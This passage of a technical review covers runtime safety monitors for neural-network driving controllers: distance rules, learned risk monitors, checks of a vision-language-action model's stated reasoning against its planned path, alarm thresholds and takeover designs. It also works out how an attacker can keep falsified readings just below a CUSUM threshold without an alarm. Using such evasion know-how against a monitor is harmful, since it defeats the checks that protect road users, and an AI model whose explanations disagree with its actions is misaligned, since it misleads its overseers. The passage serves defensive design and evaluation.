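However, the monitor has to make assumptions about how other drivers behave. In the RSS formula, a low value for $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ allows short gaps, but the car may hit a vehicle that brakes harder than assumed. With an unlimited value, the formula would treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. At 20 m/s, the required gap would rise from 15.4 m to 40.4 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set these values. If manufacturers chose their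 own, a company could make its monitor intervene less often by assuming that other drivers brake gently.

The safe set can also be too small. At 20 m/s, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 33 m to stop, but one accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² can move over 2 m within about 18 m. If the gap is 25 m and the next lane is free, swerving would prevent a crash that braking could not. A monitor that applies only the single-lane distance rule would reject the swerve unless the car also braked, and braking hard can make swerving more difficult. RSS includes rules for sideways movement that can allow such manoeuvres, but the monitor then needs reliable measurements of the next lane and the traffic behind.

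Some dangerous commands satisfy every distance rule. A car can turn the wrong way into an empty one-way street or run a red light at a deserted junction while staying far from any other vehicle. To catch these errors, the monitor would need a map or its own way of reading signs and signals. Distance rules also allow unnecessary braking. If the network brakes hard for a shadow, the distance to the car ahead only increases, but a driver behind may be unable to stop. RSS would hold that driver responsible for following too closely, because it aims to keep the automated car from ever causing an accident and does not promise that the car will never be in one.

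## Predicting what the learned controller should have done

A monitor that predicted what the controller should have commanded and compared it with the actual command could catch errors that distance rules miss, such as running a red light or braking for a shadow. The monitor can easily make this prediction almost exactly from a written control law, but a neural network has no such law, so the monitor needs another source, and most of the available sources make the same mistakes as the network.

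### Recomputing a written control law

The controller in the motor test by Lesi and colleagues receives the motor's speed every 50 milliseconds and sets its power. Their detector models this controller with two equations:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + u_{k-1}, \qquad y_k = 5.775\,x_k + 3.725\,u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the gap between the desired and the measured speed at step $k$, $x_k$ is the running total of earlier gaps, and $y_k$ is the command, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the total is 10 and the present gap is 2, the command should be 65.2. If an attacker raises it by 10%, as in the experiments, the bus carries 71.7, and the residual of 6.5 reveals the change.

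Lesi and colleagues treat their model of the controller as practically free of error because the controller is software that executes a known formula, whereas a motor's response varies with its load.

Even this detector can miss falsified inputs, because recomputing a command tests only whether the command follows from its inputs. When Lesi and colleagues falsified the speed reading inside the sensor's own ECU, the controller residual did not respond. The controller had computed the right command for the wrong speed, and the detector had received the same wrong speed over the bus.

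### Running an exact copy of the network

A trained neural network is also a fixed computation, so a second computer can run the same network on the same images and compare the results. The copy needs the same memory of earlier images and, if the network picks its output partly at random, the same random numbers. Any remaining difference means someone altered the command after the network produced it, or one of the two computers is faulty.

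Message authentication already detects changes made on the bus, and it uses far fewer resources than the copy. The copy adds protection against tampering inside the controller's ECU, where an attacker could replace the command before the ECU computes the authentication code.

A copy of the network cannot detect the network's own errors. If the controller fails to recognise the stopped car 40 m ahead and commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the copy receives the same image, makes the same mistake and predicts 1 m/s², so the residual is zero. An adversarial input would fool both in the same way. Fitting a simpler model to recorded drives, as Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues do in *AVMON* to obtain control invariants, would not help either, because the fitted model would reproduce any mistake the controller makes regularly.

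### Asking a second model

A second network with a different design and different training data might recognise the car that the controller missed. But the two will also disagree in cases where both are right. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of a wide lane, and the controller would pass it on the left while the second network would pass it on the right. Their steering commands have opposite signs, so the monitor raises an alarm although either path is safe. Averaging the two commands would steer the car into the branch.

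In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared the paths planned by VAD, an end-to-end driving network, with what human drivers did in the same recorded scenes. Three seconds ahead, the planned position was more than 1 m too far forward or back in 79.2% of the frames they could compare, and more than 1 m off to the side in 31.5%. Yet the plan came within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian in only 12.8% of frames. A monitor that used the human driver as its second model, with an alarm threshold of 1 m, would have flagged about four plans in five. Some of those alarms would have been justified, since VAD does make mistakes, but many would only have reflected a different choice of speed.

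Retraining the same planner several times reduces differences in design but makes shared errors more likely. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, retrained part of VAD and part of another planner, UniAD, to get five versions of each. They wanted to predict which plans would come within 1 m of another road user, and scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous plan receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%.

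A simple rule checks whether the planned path overlaps the planner's own predictions of where others will be. It reached 78.6% with one UniAD planner and 81.5% with a vote among five. For VAD, the vote did slightly worse than the single planner (70.0% against 71.6%), so the four additional planners helped very little. Another method needs only one network. It switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the resulting plans vary. This reached 64.0% for UniAD on recorded drives and 50.4%, no better than guessing, in simulated near-crashes.

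### Learning which commands fit a scene

A detector can also learn from examples which commands normally go with which situations. It then classifies each command as fitting the situation or not, without producing a command of its own.

Micale and colleagues recorded the drives for CAHOOT in the simulator MetaDrive. Five people drove 107 sessions with a gaming steering wheel, and the simulator's AI drove others. The intruder switched at random between zero values, random values and replays of the driver's earlier commands. The detector received the commands, the car's speed, rate of turn and lane position, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The best version, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), was right in 95.5% of cases.

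That accuracy is less impressive because a detector that flagged everything would have been right about three-quarters of the time. Each moment in the data could yield up to four combinations of genuine and forged values, only one of which was entirely genuine. The published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that CAHOOT wrongly flagged about 6% of the human drivers' genuine commands and about 46% of the AI driver's, and a monitor with the latter false-alarm rate is unusable.

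Replay attacks were the hardest to detect. They also most resemble a controller's own errors, because each value is an ordinary driving command that arrives at the wrong moment. Accuracy on them was 93.4%, but it fell to between 75% and 80% when Micale and colleagues added artificially stretched and compressed versions of the human drives to the test.

Even with perfect scores, CAHOOT would not be a check on the driver, because all the driver's own commands are labeled legitimate. More recordings of the same driver would only make the detector more likely to classify a habitual mistake as normal.

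*Road Context-aware Intrusion Detection System for Autonomous Cars* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also gives the detector a view of the road. One small neural network reduces each camera image to 100 numbers, which the detector combines with readings such as the distance to objects ahead. A second network compares this description with the messages on the CAN bus. For example, a command to keep the wheels straight does not match a road that bends left. The attacker in their tests controls the legitimate ECU and sends false values at the normal rate, so message timing does not reveal the attack. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy of up to 99.9%, well above that of a detector that learns only from earlier messages.

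The method relies on the driving model being predictable. Jiang and colleagues argue that people differ in how early they slow down for a stop sign, whereas a trained model should slow in the same way each time. In the CAHOOT results, however, the AI driver was harder to predict than the human drivers. Predictability evidently depends on the particular network, so a designer would have to measure it before relying on it.

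Jiang and colleagues also assume that the driving model "always makes wise and regular decisions", so their detector, like CAHOOT, would learn the model's habitual mistakes as normal. They propose that when the detector raises an alarm, it informs the driving model, which then stops the car. Relying on the model in this way makes sense against an outside attacker, but not when the model itself may be at fault.

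### Learning from crashes and near misses

A monitor can learn to recognize the controller's own mistakes if its training labels record what happened instead of who sent the command. Xiong and colleagues did this with RiskMonitor. It reads the planner's tokens, which are lists of numbers the planner computes for its own plan and for each road user just before turning them into paths. A small network added to the unchanged planner learns from recorded scenes which tokens precede a plan that comes within 1 m of a road user. A fuller version also receives the distances between the planned path and each road user's predicted path.

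On recorded drives, the fuller version reached an AUROC of 90.3% to 90.8% with four planners, compared with 71.6% to 78.6% for the overlap rule. The overlap rule was fairly precise, but it found an overlap in only 45% to 61% of the dangerous cases.

Xiong and colleagues then connected the monitor to the car's brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images of imminent collisions. When the risk score passed a threshold, the car braked to a standstill at up to 6 m/s². The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

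| Other vehicle | UniAD alone | Braking on the overlap rule | RiskMonitor, tokens only | RiskMonitor, tokens and distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Approaching from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The fuller version cut collisions by 62.9%, but the overlap rule alone achieved about three-quarters of that reduction. For stationary vehicles, the rule did almost as well as the learned monitor. The learned monitor's clear advantage was in head-on encounters, where the rule hardly helped.

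Every scenario in this test was dangerous, so the test did not penalize unnecessary braking. The recorded drives give a better idea of how often false alarms would occur. With one false alarm every two minutes, the fuller RiskMonitor detected only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes. It detected 71% to 84% with one false alarm every 30 seconds. Xiong and colleagues do not claim the system is ready for real roads.

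Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied a similar idea to a wider range of failures, including red-light and stop-sign violations and departures from the route as well as collisions. Their monitor reads the planner's internal numbers for other road users, for the car itself and for the map. It gives each element $n$ a score $\ell_n$, using weights that it learned separately for each of these three groups, and combines the $N$ scores into one:

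$$g = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n/\tau}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose one road user scores 5 and 99 other elements score −3. A plain average would be −2.9, which converts to a risk of about 5%, even though one road user is dangerous. The formula gives a score of 0.43, which converts to a risk of about 61%.

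Liang and colleagues tested how well the monitor predicted failures in the next two seconds on 44 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. With the planner DriveTransformer, its AUROC was 83.3%, compared with 71.5% for a method that looks for sudden changes in recent plans and commands. But when thresholds were set to flag 5% of harmless frames, the two methods each warned of about half the failures (49.7% and 50.5%). The new monitor's average warning time was 0.70 s against 0.63 s, counting missed failures as zero. At 20 frames a second, flagging 5% of harmless frames means about one falsely flagged frame per second on average, although these frames probably come in bursts.

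On new routes, with the thresholds unchanged, the monitor warned of 50% to 72% of failures and flagged 2.7% to 6.4% of harmless frames. It added 6.5 ms to each DriveTransformer step on a data-centre processor, or 2.7% of the planner's running time. Running an exact copy of the planner instead would double the computation.

### Internal activations or visible outputs

Both monitors use the planner's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs access to them. They trained one monitor on 512 internal numbers from VAD and another on 24 visible ones, which describe the car's own motion, the route command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. A third used both sets. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for three kinds of failure.

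| What the monitor reads | Plan deviates from the human's path by over 2 m on average | Plan comes within 1 m of a road user | Plan touches the road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers | 86.8% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| Visible numbers | 92.4% | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| Both | 91.7% | – | 80.2% |

Adding the internal numbers to the visible ones produced no statistically significant improvement. In a related test, the car's motion and route command reached 75.3%, the planned path and route command 81.5%, the internal numbers 84.4%, and all the visible numbers together 90.0%. Comparing the internal numbers with only part of the visible data would therefore have made internal access look worthwhile.

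The first column measures how far the planned path departs from a human's, which gives an advantage to a monitor that reads the planned path. A high score also does not necessarily mean that a monitor recognises bad plans. For errors in the car's direction, the route command alone reached 79.5%, because turns go wrong more often than straight driving. On sharp curves, all the monitors performed close to chance.

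The audit is less conclusive about near collisions. Its simple monitor reached only 70.5% using the internal numbers, while Xiong and colleagues reached 85.1% with tokens from the same planner and the same collection of recorded drives. The two figures are not directly comparable because Xiong and colleagues defined a near collision somewhat differently, but the audit's monitor may have missed useful information. Adding distances to other road users raised the RiskMonitor figure for VAD to 90.7%. These distances come from the planner's explicit predictions, which Advani and colleagues did not give to their visible-data monitor.

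Liang and colleagues did not compare their monitor with one trained on visible motion and plans, so their results do not show whether it needs the network's internal numbers. The visible data are the sensible starting point for a designer, because a supplier may not give access to those numbers.

Advani and colleagues also tested whether unusual inputs predict bad plans. They scored how much VAD's internal camera data differed from its training data, and used a similar score for its bird's-eye view of the scene. The scores had AUROCs of 50.0% and 52.6%, where 50% is chance level, so neither was useful for predicting bad plans in this test.

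### Comparing the path with the stated reasoning

Vision-language-action models seem to offer another prediction, because some of them describe the planned maneuver in text. If the text describes a lane change but the path stays in the lane, at least one of them is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this check on Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that produces a short explanation and a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

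They first judged whether the text in 150 examples could serve as a standard, and in 50 it could not. Most of these texts relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. The explanations were more reliable for routine driving, such as staying in lane (61 of 75), than for lane changes (16 of 42).

In 26 of the 100 examples with reliable text, the path did not match the manoeuvre stated in the text. To find these cases automatically, Yu and colleagues gave the text and the path's coordinates to a language model, which rated how well they matched. Using coordinates alone caused many false alarms on bends. In one example, the stated manoeuvre was a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.6 m to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. The car had moved left within its lane.

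Adding the path's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map, solved much of this problem. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the check found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. With coordinates alone, it found 18 and raised 15 false alarms. Adding the lane position raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.61 to 0.82.

Speed is a problem for this kind of monitor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another language model, typically took 3.75 s per check, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 75 m. A model that outputs a rating without writing text took 0.10 s and found 23 mismatches, but raised 22 false alarms. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5.

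A mismatch between the path and the text was a useful warning, since 7 of the 9 unsafe paths in the reliable examples contradicted the text. The other 2 agreed with it, as did 5 of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set of hazardous scenes, so even a perfect consistency check would have passed all 7 unsafe paths that agreed with the text.

The text and the path can agree because both come from the same misunderstanding. If the model fails to detect the stopped car, it may write that the lane is clear and plan to accelerate. Yu and colleagues cite tests suggesting that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning influences its actions. If so, the text is more informative about the model's intended action, but an error in the reasoning can also carry over into the path. A mismatch between the text and the path does not show which one is wrong, because a safe path may accompany a false explanation. People had also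 removed the unreliable texts before this test, which a monitor in a car would have to do by itself.

### What the monitors share with the controller

Most of these monitors lose independence because their information passes through the controller or comes from the same sensors.

| Monitor | Source of its information | If the controller's camera image does not show the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
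| Exact copy | The controller's input | Predicts the same wrong command |
| CAHOOT | Vehicle data and, in the tests, exact vehicle positions from the simulator | Depends on which sensor supplies the positions on a real road |
| Jiang and colleagues | The same images and distance readings as the driving model | Only a separate distance reading could reveal the car |
| RiskMonitor; Liang and colleagues | Numbers that the controller computes | The car may be missing from those numbers |
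| Visible-data monitor by Advani and colleagues | The car's motion, route command and planned path | Has no direct information about the stopped car |
| Reasoning check by Yu and colleagues | The controller's text and path, plus a map | Text and path can agree that the lane is clear |

RiskMonitor reports that between 10.6% and 20.7% of the dangerous plans in the recorded drives involved an object that the planner had not detected. The tokens still held some indirect evidence of danger, and the token-only version ranked these plans almost as well as the other dangerous plans. But at a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless plans, it caught a smaller share of them than of the other dangerous plans with all four planners. With UniAD, which passes only the objects it is tracking to its later stages, both versions of the monitor caught few. In one simulated run, UniAD failed to detect a bus directly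 ahead, the token-only monitor predicted no crash, and the car hit the bus.

To catch that error, the monitor would need a description of the scene from a sensor the controller does not use. A designer could train a similar risk predictor on separate radar data and the controller's planned path. The predictor could learn from real collisions and near misses without relying on the controller's list of obstacles. However, it would need its own software to detect other road users, and any vehicle that this software wrongly placed in the lane could cause a false alarm.

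## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing the response

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the monitor does next. If it only adds a line to a log, someone may waste a few minutes reading it. If it brakes hard at 20 m/s, a driver close behind may run into the car. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) cites a 2022 entry in the AI Incident Database about a pile-up in a tunnel, allegedly caused by a Tesla that braked suddenly in self-driving mode.

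The designer has to choose the alarm threshold and the response together. A low threshold catches dangers early but causes more false alarms, which are acceptable only if the response is mild. Full braking requires stronger evidence, but the car uses up the distance it needs to stop while the system waits for that evidence.

### Reporting to a security centre

In-vehicle intrusion detection usually takes the mild option. AUTOSAR's standard for it centres on an IDS manager, a software component that collects and filters the findings of an ECU's detectors:

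1. A detector reports a security event, such as a failed message authentication.
2. The manager buffers the event and passes it through a chain of filters. According to AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2021), some of these block events, one forwards only every nth event, and another aggregates events.
3. An event that passes the whole chain becomes a "qualified security event".
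4. A separate reporter receives the qualified events, and the car can send them to the manufacturer's security operations centre.

The filters spare analysts repeated reports of the same attack, which add little to the first. They would be dangerous in a monitor that has to brake the car. If the monitor checks ten times a second, a filter that forwards only every tenth event could delay a warning by 0.9 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 18 m.

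A qualified event has passed the filters but may still be a false alarm. In *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Valappil, Vogel and colleagues point out that the manager cannot confirm an intruder is present. They propose adding software that matches combinations of events with known attack patterns, and a forensic unit that rates the severity and suggests a reaction suited to the ECU's safety level. They want the car to be able to react without the security centre because an attacker could cut the connection. They leave the forensic unit to future work and note that false positives from anomaly detectors make automatic prevention difficult.

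### From flagged frames to false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second and has a false-alarm rate of 0.006 per frame, a figure from a published test. An hour of safe driving contains 36,000 frames, so the monitor wrongly flags 216 of them.

A common remedy is to require three flagged frames in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.006³, or about 1 in 4.6 million, and a false alarm would occur about once in 129 hours. But sensor errors often last for several frames. If a wrongly flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 216 wrongly flagged frames each hour form about 43 runs. 64% of these runs reach a third frame, which leaves about 28 false alarms an hour.

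The rule also adds a delay of 0.2 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m. The car approaching the stopped vehicle 40 m ahead needs 33 m to stop at 6 m/s², plus about 6 m if the brakes build up force with a time constant of 0.3 s. It just manages to stop if it brakes at the first flagged frame, but hits the vehicle at about 6 m/s (23 km/h) if it waits for the third.

A monitor that waits for several high-risk readings in a row can miss a brief warning. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a runtime monitor for driving networks, describes a simulated run with an older type of monitor that brakes when the network seems uncertain. That monitor needed three high-risk readings in a row, but the warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

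### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare enough. If the controller issues $h$ dangerous commands an hour, the monitor catches a share $d$ of them, and it raises $f$ false alarms an hour, then the share of alarms that are justified is

$$p = \frac{d\,h}{d\,h + f}$$

Suppose the controller issues one dangerous command in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them.

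| False alarms | Justified alarms |
|---|---|
| 28 an hour (three frames in a row, errors in runs) | About 1 in 28,000 |
| One in 129 hours (three in a row, independent errors) | 11% |
| One in 10,000 hours (NVIDIA's example requirement for emergency braking) | 91% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change these shares, because they depend almost entirely on how the false-alarm rate compares with the rate of real dangers.

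How large the share needs to be depends on the response. If a response prevents harm $B$ when the alarm is justified and causes harm $C$ when it is false, it does more good than harm on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If unnecessary hard braking on an empty road does a twentieth of the harm that justified braking prevents, braking is worthwhile when at least 4.8% of alarms are justified. The monitor in the middle row meets this requirement, so it may brake. With a lorry close behind, the fraction might rise to a fifth, and at least 16.7% of alarms would have to be justified, which that monitor does not achieve. A log entry does so little harm that almost any alarm justifies one.

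### Limiting false alarms over a whole trip

Counting flagged frames gives no reliable limit on false alarms because nobody knows exactly how the errors are related. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that limits the chance of any false alarm during a whole trip, without assuming that successive readings are independent.

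A barrier certificate is a function $B(x)$ that assigns a number to each state $x$ of the system, such as a car's position and speed. $B$ must never be negative and must be at least 1 in every unsafe state. As the system runs, the expected next value of $B$ must not exceed its current value. Under these conditions, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of $B$ at the starting state, so a starting value of 0.02 means a chance of at most 2%.

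Developers can train such a function on data, but the third condition may fail on the road, for instance because the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones. The test looks for evidence of this by placing bets:

1. The score $M$ starts at 1.
2. Before each new reading, the monitor chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ using only past readings. The stake is larger if the barrier value has recently been rising, and zero if it has been falling.
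3. After the reading, the monitor updates the score:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big)$$

4. It raises an alarm if the score reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm per trip.

If the certificate is valid, no bet is expected to make a profit, whatever happened before. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and only gets fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units. The alarm threshold for $\alpha$ = 5% is therefore 20. If the stake is always the largest that can never make the score negative, the score equals the current barrier value divided by the starting value. A trip that starts with a barrier value of 0.02 would then trigger the alarm when that value reaches 0.4.

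The guarantee covers one trip, and the score resets to 1 at the start of the next. A car that makes two trips a day could still have a false alarm every ten days on average. To meet a limit of one false alarm in 10,000 hours with half-hour trips, $\alpha$ would have to be 1 in 20,000 and the threshold 20,000, so the monitor would need much more evidence before it reacted.

The guarantee also requires that the monitor observe the state that the barrier function uses, and that the controller and barrier function stay the same during the trip. Cao and colleagues leave partly observable systems to future work. Most importantly, "false alarm" here means an alarm raised while the certificate is valid. If the certificate is wrong, the test may raise alarms on any number of harmless trips. In one simulated system with added disturbances, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none reached an unsafe state.

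The researchers tested a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, not a car, with faults such as commands rotated by 90 to 180 degrees. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor, and in 19 when an alarm locked the joints. To react early, they lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. With a constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. In some runs it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping is also an easier choice for a robot arm than for a car in traffic.

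### Six responses

| Response | Suitable when | Unsafe or too late when |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The fault develops slowly, such as gradual brake wear | The danger is seconds away |
| Limit the command | The nearest permitted value still does the job | The situation requires a value beyond the limit, or the opposite action |
| Block the command | A driver or another controller is ready to act | Nothing else is controlling the car |
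| Switch to a simpler controller | That controller can still avoid a crash from the present position and speed | The last chance to brake or steer clear has passed |
| Brake | There is enough room ahead and behind | The gap ahead is too short, or a vehicle is following closely |
| Hand over to a person | An attentive driver has several seconds | Nobody is at the wheel, or the danger leaves less than the driver's reaction time |

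Blocking the command to accelerate would, by itself, barely help the car approaching the stopped vehicle. The car would coast into the vehicle after 2.0 s instead of accelerating into it after 1.9 s. A driver who needs 2.5 s to react would also be too late.

Braking force matters as much as timing. Suppose the alarm is false and another car is following 15 m behind, also at 20 m/s, with a driver who reacts after 1 s and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the monitor also brakes at 6 m/s², the follower hits the car with a speed difference of 6 m/s. If the monitor brakes at 3 m/s², the follower avoids a collision with 12 m to spare. But if the alarm is correct and a stopped vehicle is 40 m ahead, a car braking at 3 m/s² would still hit it at almost 13 m/s.

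A monitor can therefore respond in stages, braking gently at the first flagged frame and fully at the third. In the example, this saves about 2 m compared with waiting until the third frame to brake. If the alarm disappears after one or two frames, the car has only slowed slightly.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which Sha described in 2001, runs a simple, verified controller alongside a more capable, unverified one, in this case the neural network. A decision module gives control to the simple controller when the car is about to leave its safety limits. The designer then has to verify only the decision module and the simple controller.

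Switching to a simple controller works only if the switch happens while the vehicle still has room to stop, and if the simple controller does not rely on the network's list of obstacles.

*Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Simplex switch with LMDrive, a driving network that takes text as well as camera and lidar data. Its main proposal was to improve the text. The network received a single instruction to turn left but yield to a pedestrian 5 m to the right, instead of separate messages to turn left and watch for pedestrians.

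Before a junction, the decision module checked whether the planned path turned in the instructed direction. It also checked whether the car was stuck with the accelerator pressed. If either check found a fault, a rule-based controller took over for at least a second. That controller had the simulator's exact positions for all vehicles, which no real car has.

The switch never activated in the 96 route runs that Li and colleagues logged, but adding the monitor still changed the driving score. This score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other violations. With the original text, the monitor raised a fine-tuned LMDrive's score slightly, from 32.49 to 33.17. With the improved text, the score fell from 40.45 to 35.74.

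They attribute the drop to a limit in the monitor's software, which capped steering at 80% of the maximum even when the monitor detected no fault. The improved text led the network to steer more sharply around hazards, and the cap restricted these manoeuvres. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the monitor without the cap. The 95% confidence intervals of the two scores also overlap slightly, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

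A simpler monitor, which braked fully whenever the time to collision fell below 2 s, did much worse, and the score fell from 32.49 to 22.02. False alarms made the car stop repeatedly until it ran out of time. Penalties for violations also increased, so the extra braking did not make the driving safer.

### Argus: taking over and handing back

Argus, the system developed by Wang and colleagues, can take control from a driving network and return it later. It predicts how the car and other road users will move over the next 3 s, and checks for collisions and missed stop signals. It also detects when the car has stopped for no good reason. When Argus takes over, a rule-based driver plans a path around obstacles and adjusts the speed to what is ahead.

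With the driving network UniAD, Argus takes over when four of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal. It returns control after 20 clear checks in a row. The longer requirement for returning control prevents rapid switching when the danger is near the threshold.

Argus prevented 64% of violations in simulation with three driving networks. It raised UniAD's driving score from 44.6 to 68.6 on a set of 220 short routes. On average, it took over before 94% of violations, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary.

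The last figure would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where hazards are much rarer than on the test routes. If hazards were 1,000 times rarer and the rate of unnecessary takeovers stayed the same, fewer than one takeover in 500 would be necessary. An unnecessary takeover by Argus may be less harmful than full braking because the car keeps driving, but the test did not separately measure the harm from unnecessary takeovers.

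Wang and colleagues also varied the threshold with UniAD on ten routes.

| Checks that must predict danger | Necessary takeovers | Violations preceded by a takeover | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 78.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 100% | 80.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 83.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 57% | 67% | 68.7 |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 64.6 |

Requiring more evidence for an alarm helped up to a threshold of four checks out of five. Above that, Argus began to miss dangers. Ten routes contain few violations, so the exact best setting is uncertain. Returning control after 10 clear checks instead of 20 lowered the score to 75.2.

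Argus has two weaknesses as an independent monitor. It builds its picture of the surroundings from camera images, so glare could affect both Argus and the driving network at once. Building that picture also slows each check to about 0.37 s. Four such checks in a row would take 1.5 s, during which a real car moving at 20 m/s would travel 29 m.

### AutoAgent0: recovering after a rejected plan

A car that stops for every doubtful plan may never reach its destination. To avoid this, *AutoAgent0* looks for another manoeuvre after rejecting the network's plans. A separate detector, which also uses lidar and radar, provides information about the surroundings. Fixed rules use this information to score each planned path for collisions, drivable space, progress and lane keeping. If no path scores at least 0.43, a vision-language model picks one of 15 basic manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or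 passing on the left. The same rules check the resulting path before the car follows it, and the car brakes if no path passes.

On 200 simulated routes with unusual hazards, the driving network SparseDriveV2 completed 63.4% successfully and had 0.445 collisions per route. Adding only the rules, with braking as the response, cut collisions to 0.095 but also lowered success to 60.0%. Better detection of the surroundings then lowered collisions to 0.050 and raised success to 74.0%. Adding recovery manoeuvres raised success further, to 83.4%, but also raised collisions to 0.145.

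A test of different thresholds on 34 routes shows the same conflict.

| Minimum score for a path | Successful routes | Collisions per route | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.6% | 0.176 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 88.2% | 0.059 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 76.5% | 0.029 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 64.7% | 0 | 12 |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions but left the car stuck on about a third of the routes. The best setting depends on how much worse a collision is than a stranded car, but both count equally as failures in the success rate.

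*AutoAgent0* also compares its monitor with simpler ones on 160 routes. A monitor that braked according to the RSS distance rules lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, while AutoAgent0 raised it to 83.8%. However, the simpler monitors were at a disadvantage because the car followed their corrections only if these scored higher than the network's own plan. In one run, the RSS monitor requested braking for animals crossing the road, but the network's plan scored higher, so the car braked too late and hit them.

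The main obstacle to using AutoAgent0 on the road is the time it needs to choose a manoeuvre. The vision-language model typically took 4.2 s, and the simulator paused while the model ran. A real car at 20 m/s would travel 84 m in that time, so it would need a separate, faster safety control to brake while the model was still choosing.

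## How much a knowing attacker can change without an alarm

An attacker who knows a monitor's settings can keep a falsification just below the alarm threshold. The danger depends on how large the undetected error can grow, which the designer can calculate in advance.

A stricter threshold reduces this error but cannot eliminate it. Quinonez and colleagues observe that a vehicle would not need sensors if its designers knew exactly how it would respond to every command. Real models leave out gusts, worn tyres and small slopes, so predictions and readings always differ a little. A monitor must tolerate some difference to avoid raising alarms throughout normal driving, and an attacker can use that tolerance.

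### Two metres in three seconds

Quinonez and colleagues worked out the worst case for their detector SAVIOR and its cumulative sum (CUSUM). The largest false reading that raises no alarm is

$$Y^a(k) = \hat Y(k) \pm \big(\tau + b - S(k)\big)$$

where $\hat Y(k)$ is the predicted reading, $S(k)$ the running total, $b$ the allowance and $\tau$ the threshold.

Suppose a monitor checks the car's position ten times a second, with an allowance $b$ = 0.05 m and a threshold $\tau$ = 0.5 m. The first false reading can be off by 0.55 m, which raises the total from zero to exactly the threshold. Each later reading can differ from its prediction by only 0.05 m, which the allowance cancels, because any larger difference would push the total over the threshold.

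These small differences add up if the estimator accepts each false reading as the car's true position, because the next prediction then starts from the wrong place.

| False readings so far | Time | Latest undetected residual | Error in the estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.55 m | 0.55 m |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.05 m | 0.60 m |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.05 m | 1.0 m |
| 30 | 3 s | 0.05 m | 2.0 m |

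Two metres is more than half the width of a typical lane. If the controller uses the false position to centre the car, it will steer the car out of its lane.

After $n$ readings the error is $\tau + nb$, so the allowance soon matters more than the threshold. Halving the threshold reduces the error after three seconds to 1.75 m, while halving the allowance reduces it to 1.25 m. An estimator that moves only a fifth of the way towards each reading would be off by 0.4 m after three seconds, but it would also take longer to correct errors that the attacker didn't cause.

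A designer can add the worst-case error to a safety margin. If the falsified value is the gap to a stopped car and the reading is 2 m too long, a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes 0.1 s too late. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car at about 4.9 m/s (18 km/h). Adding 2 m to the required distance prevents this for the first three seconds of falsification. But after ten seconds the error could be 5.5 m, and it would keep growing by half a metre every second.

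### Drones under two detectors

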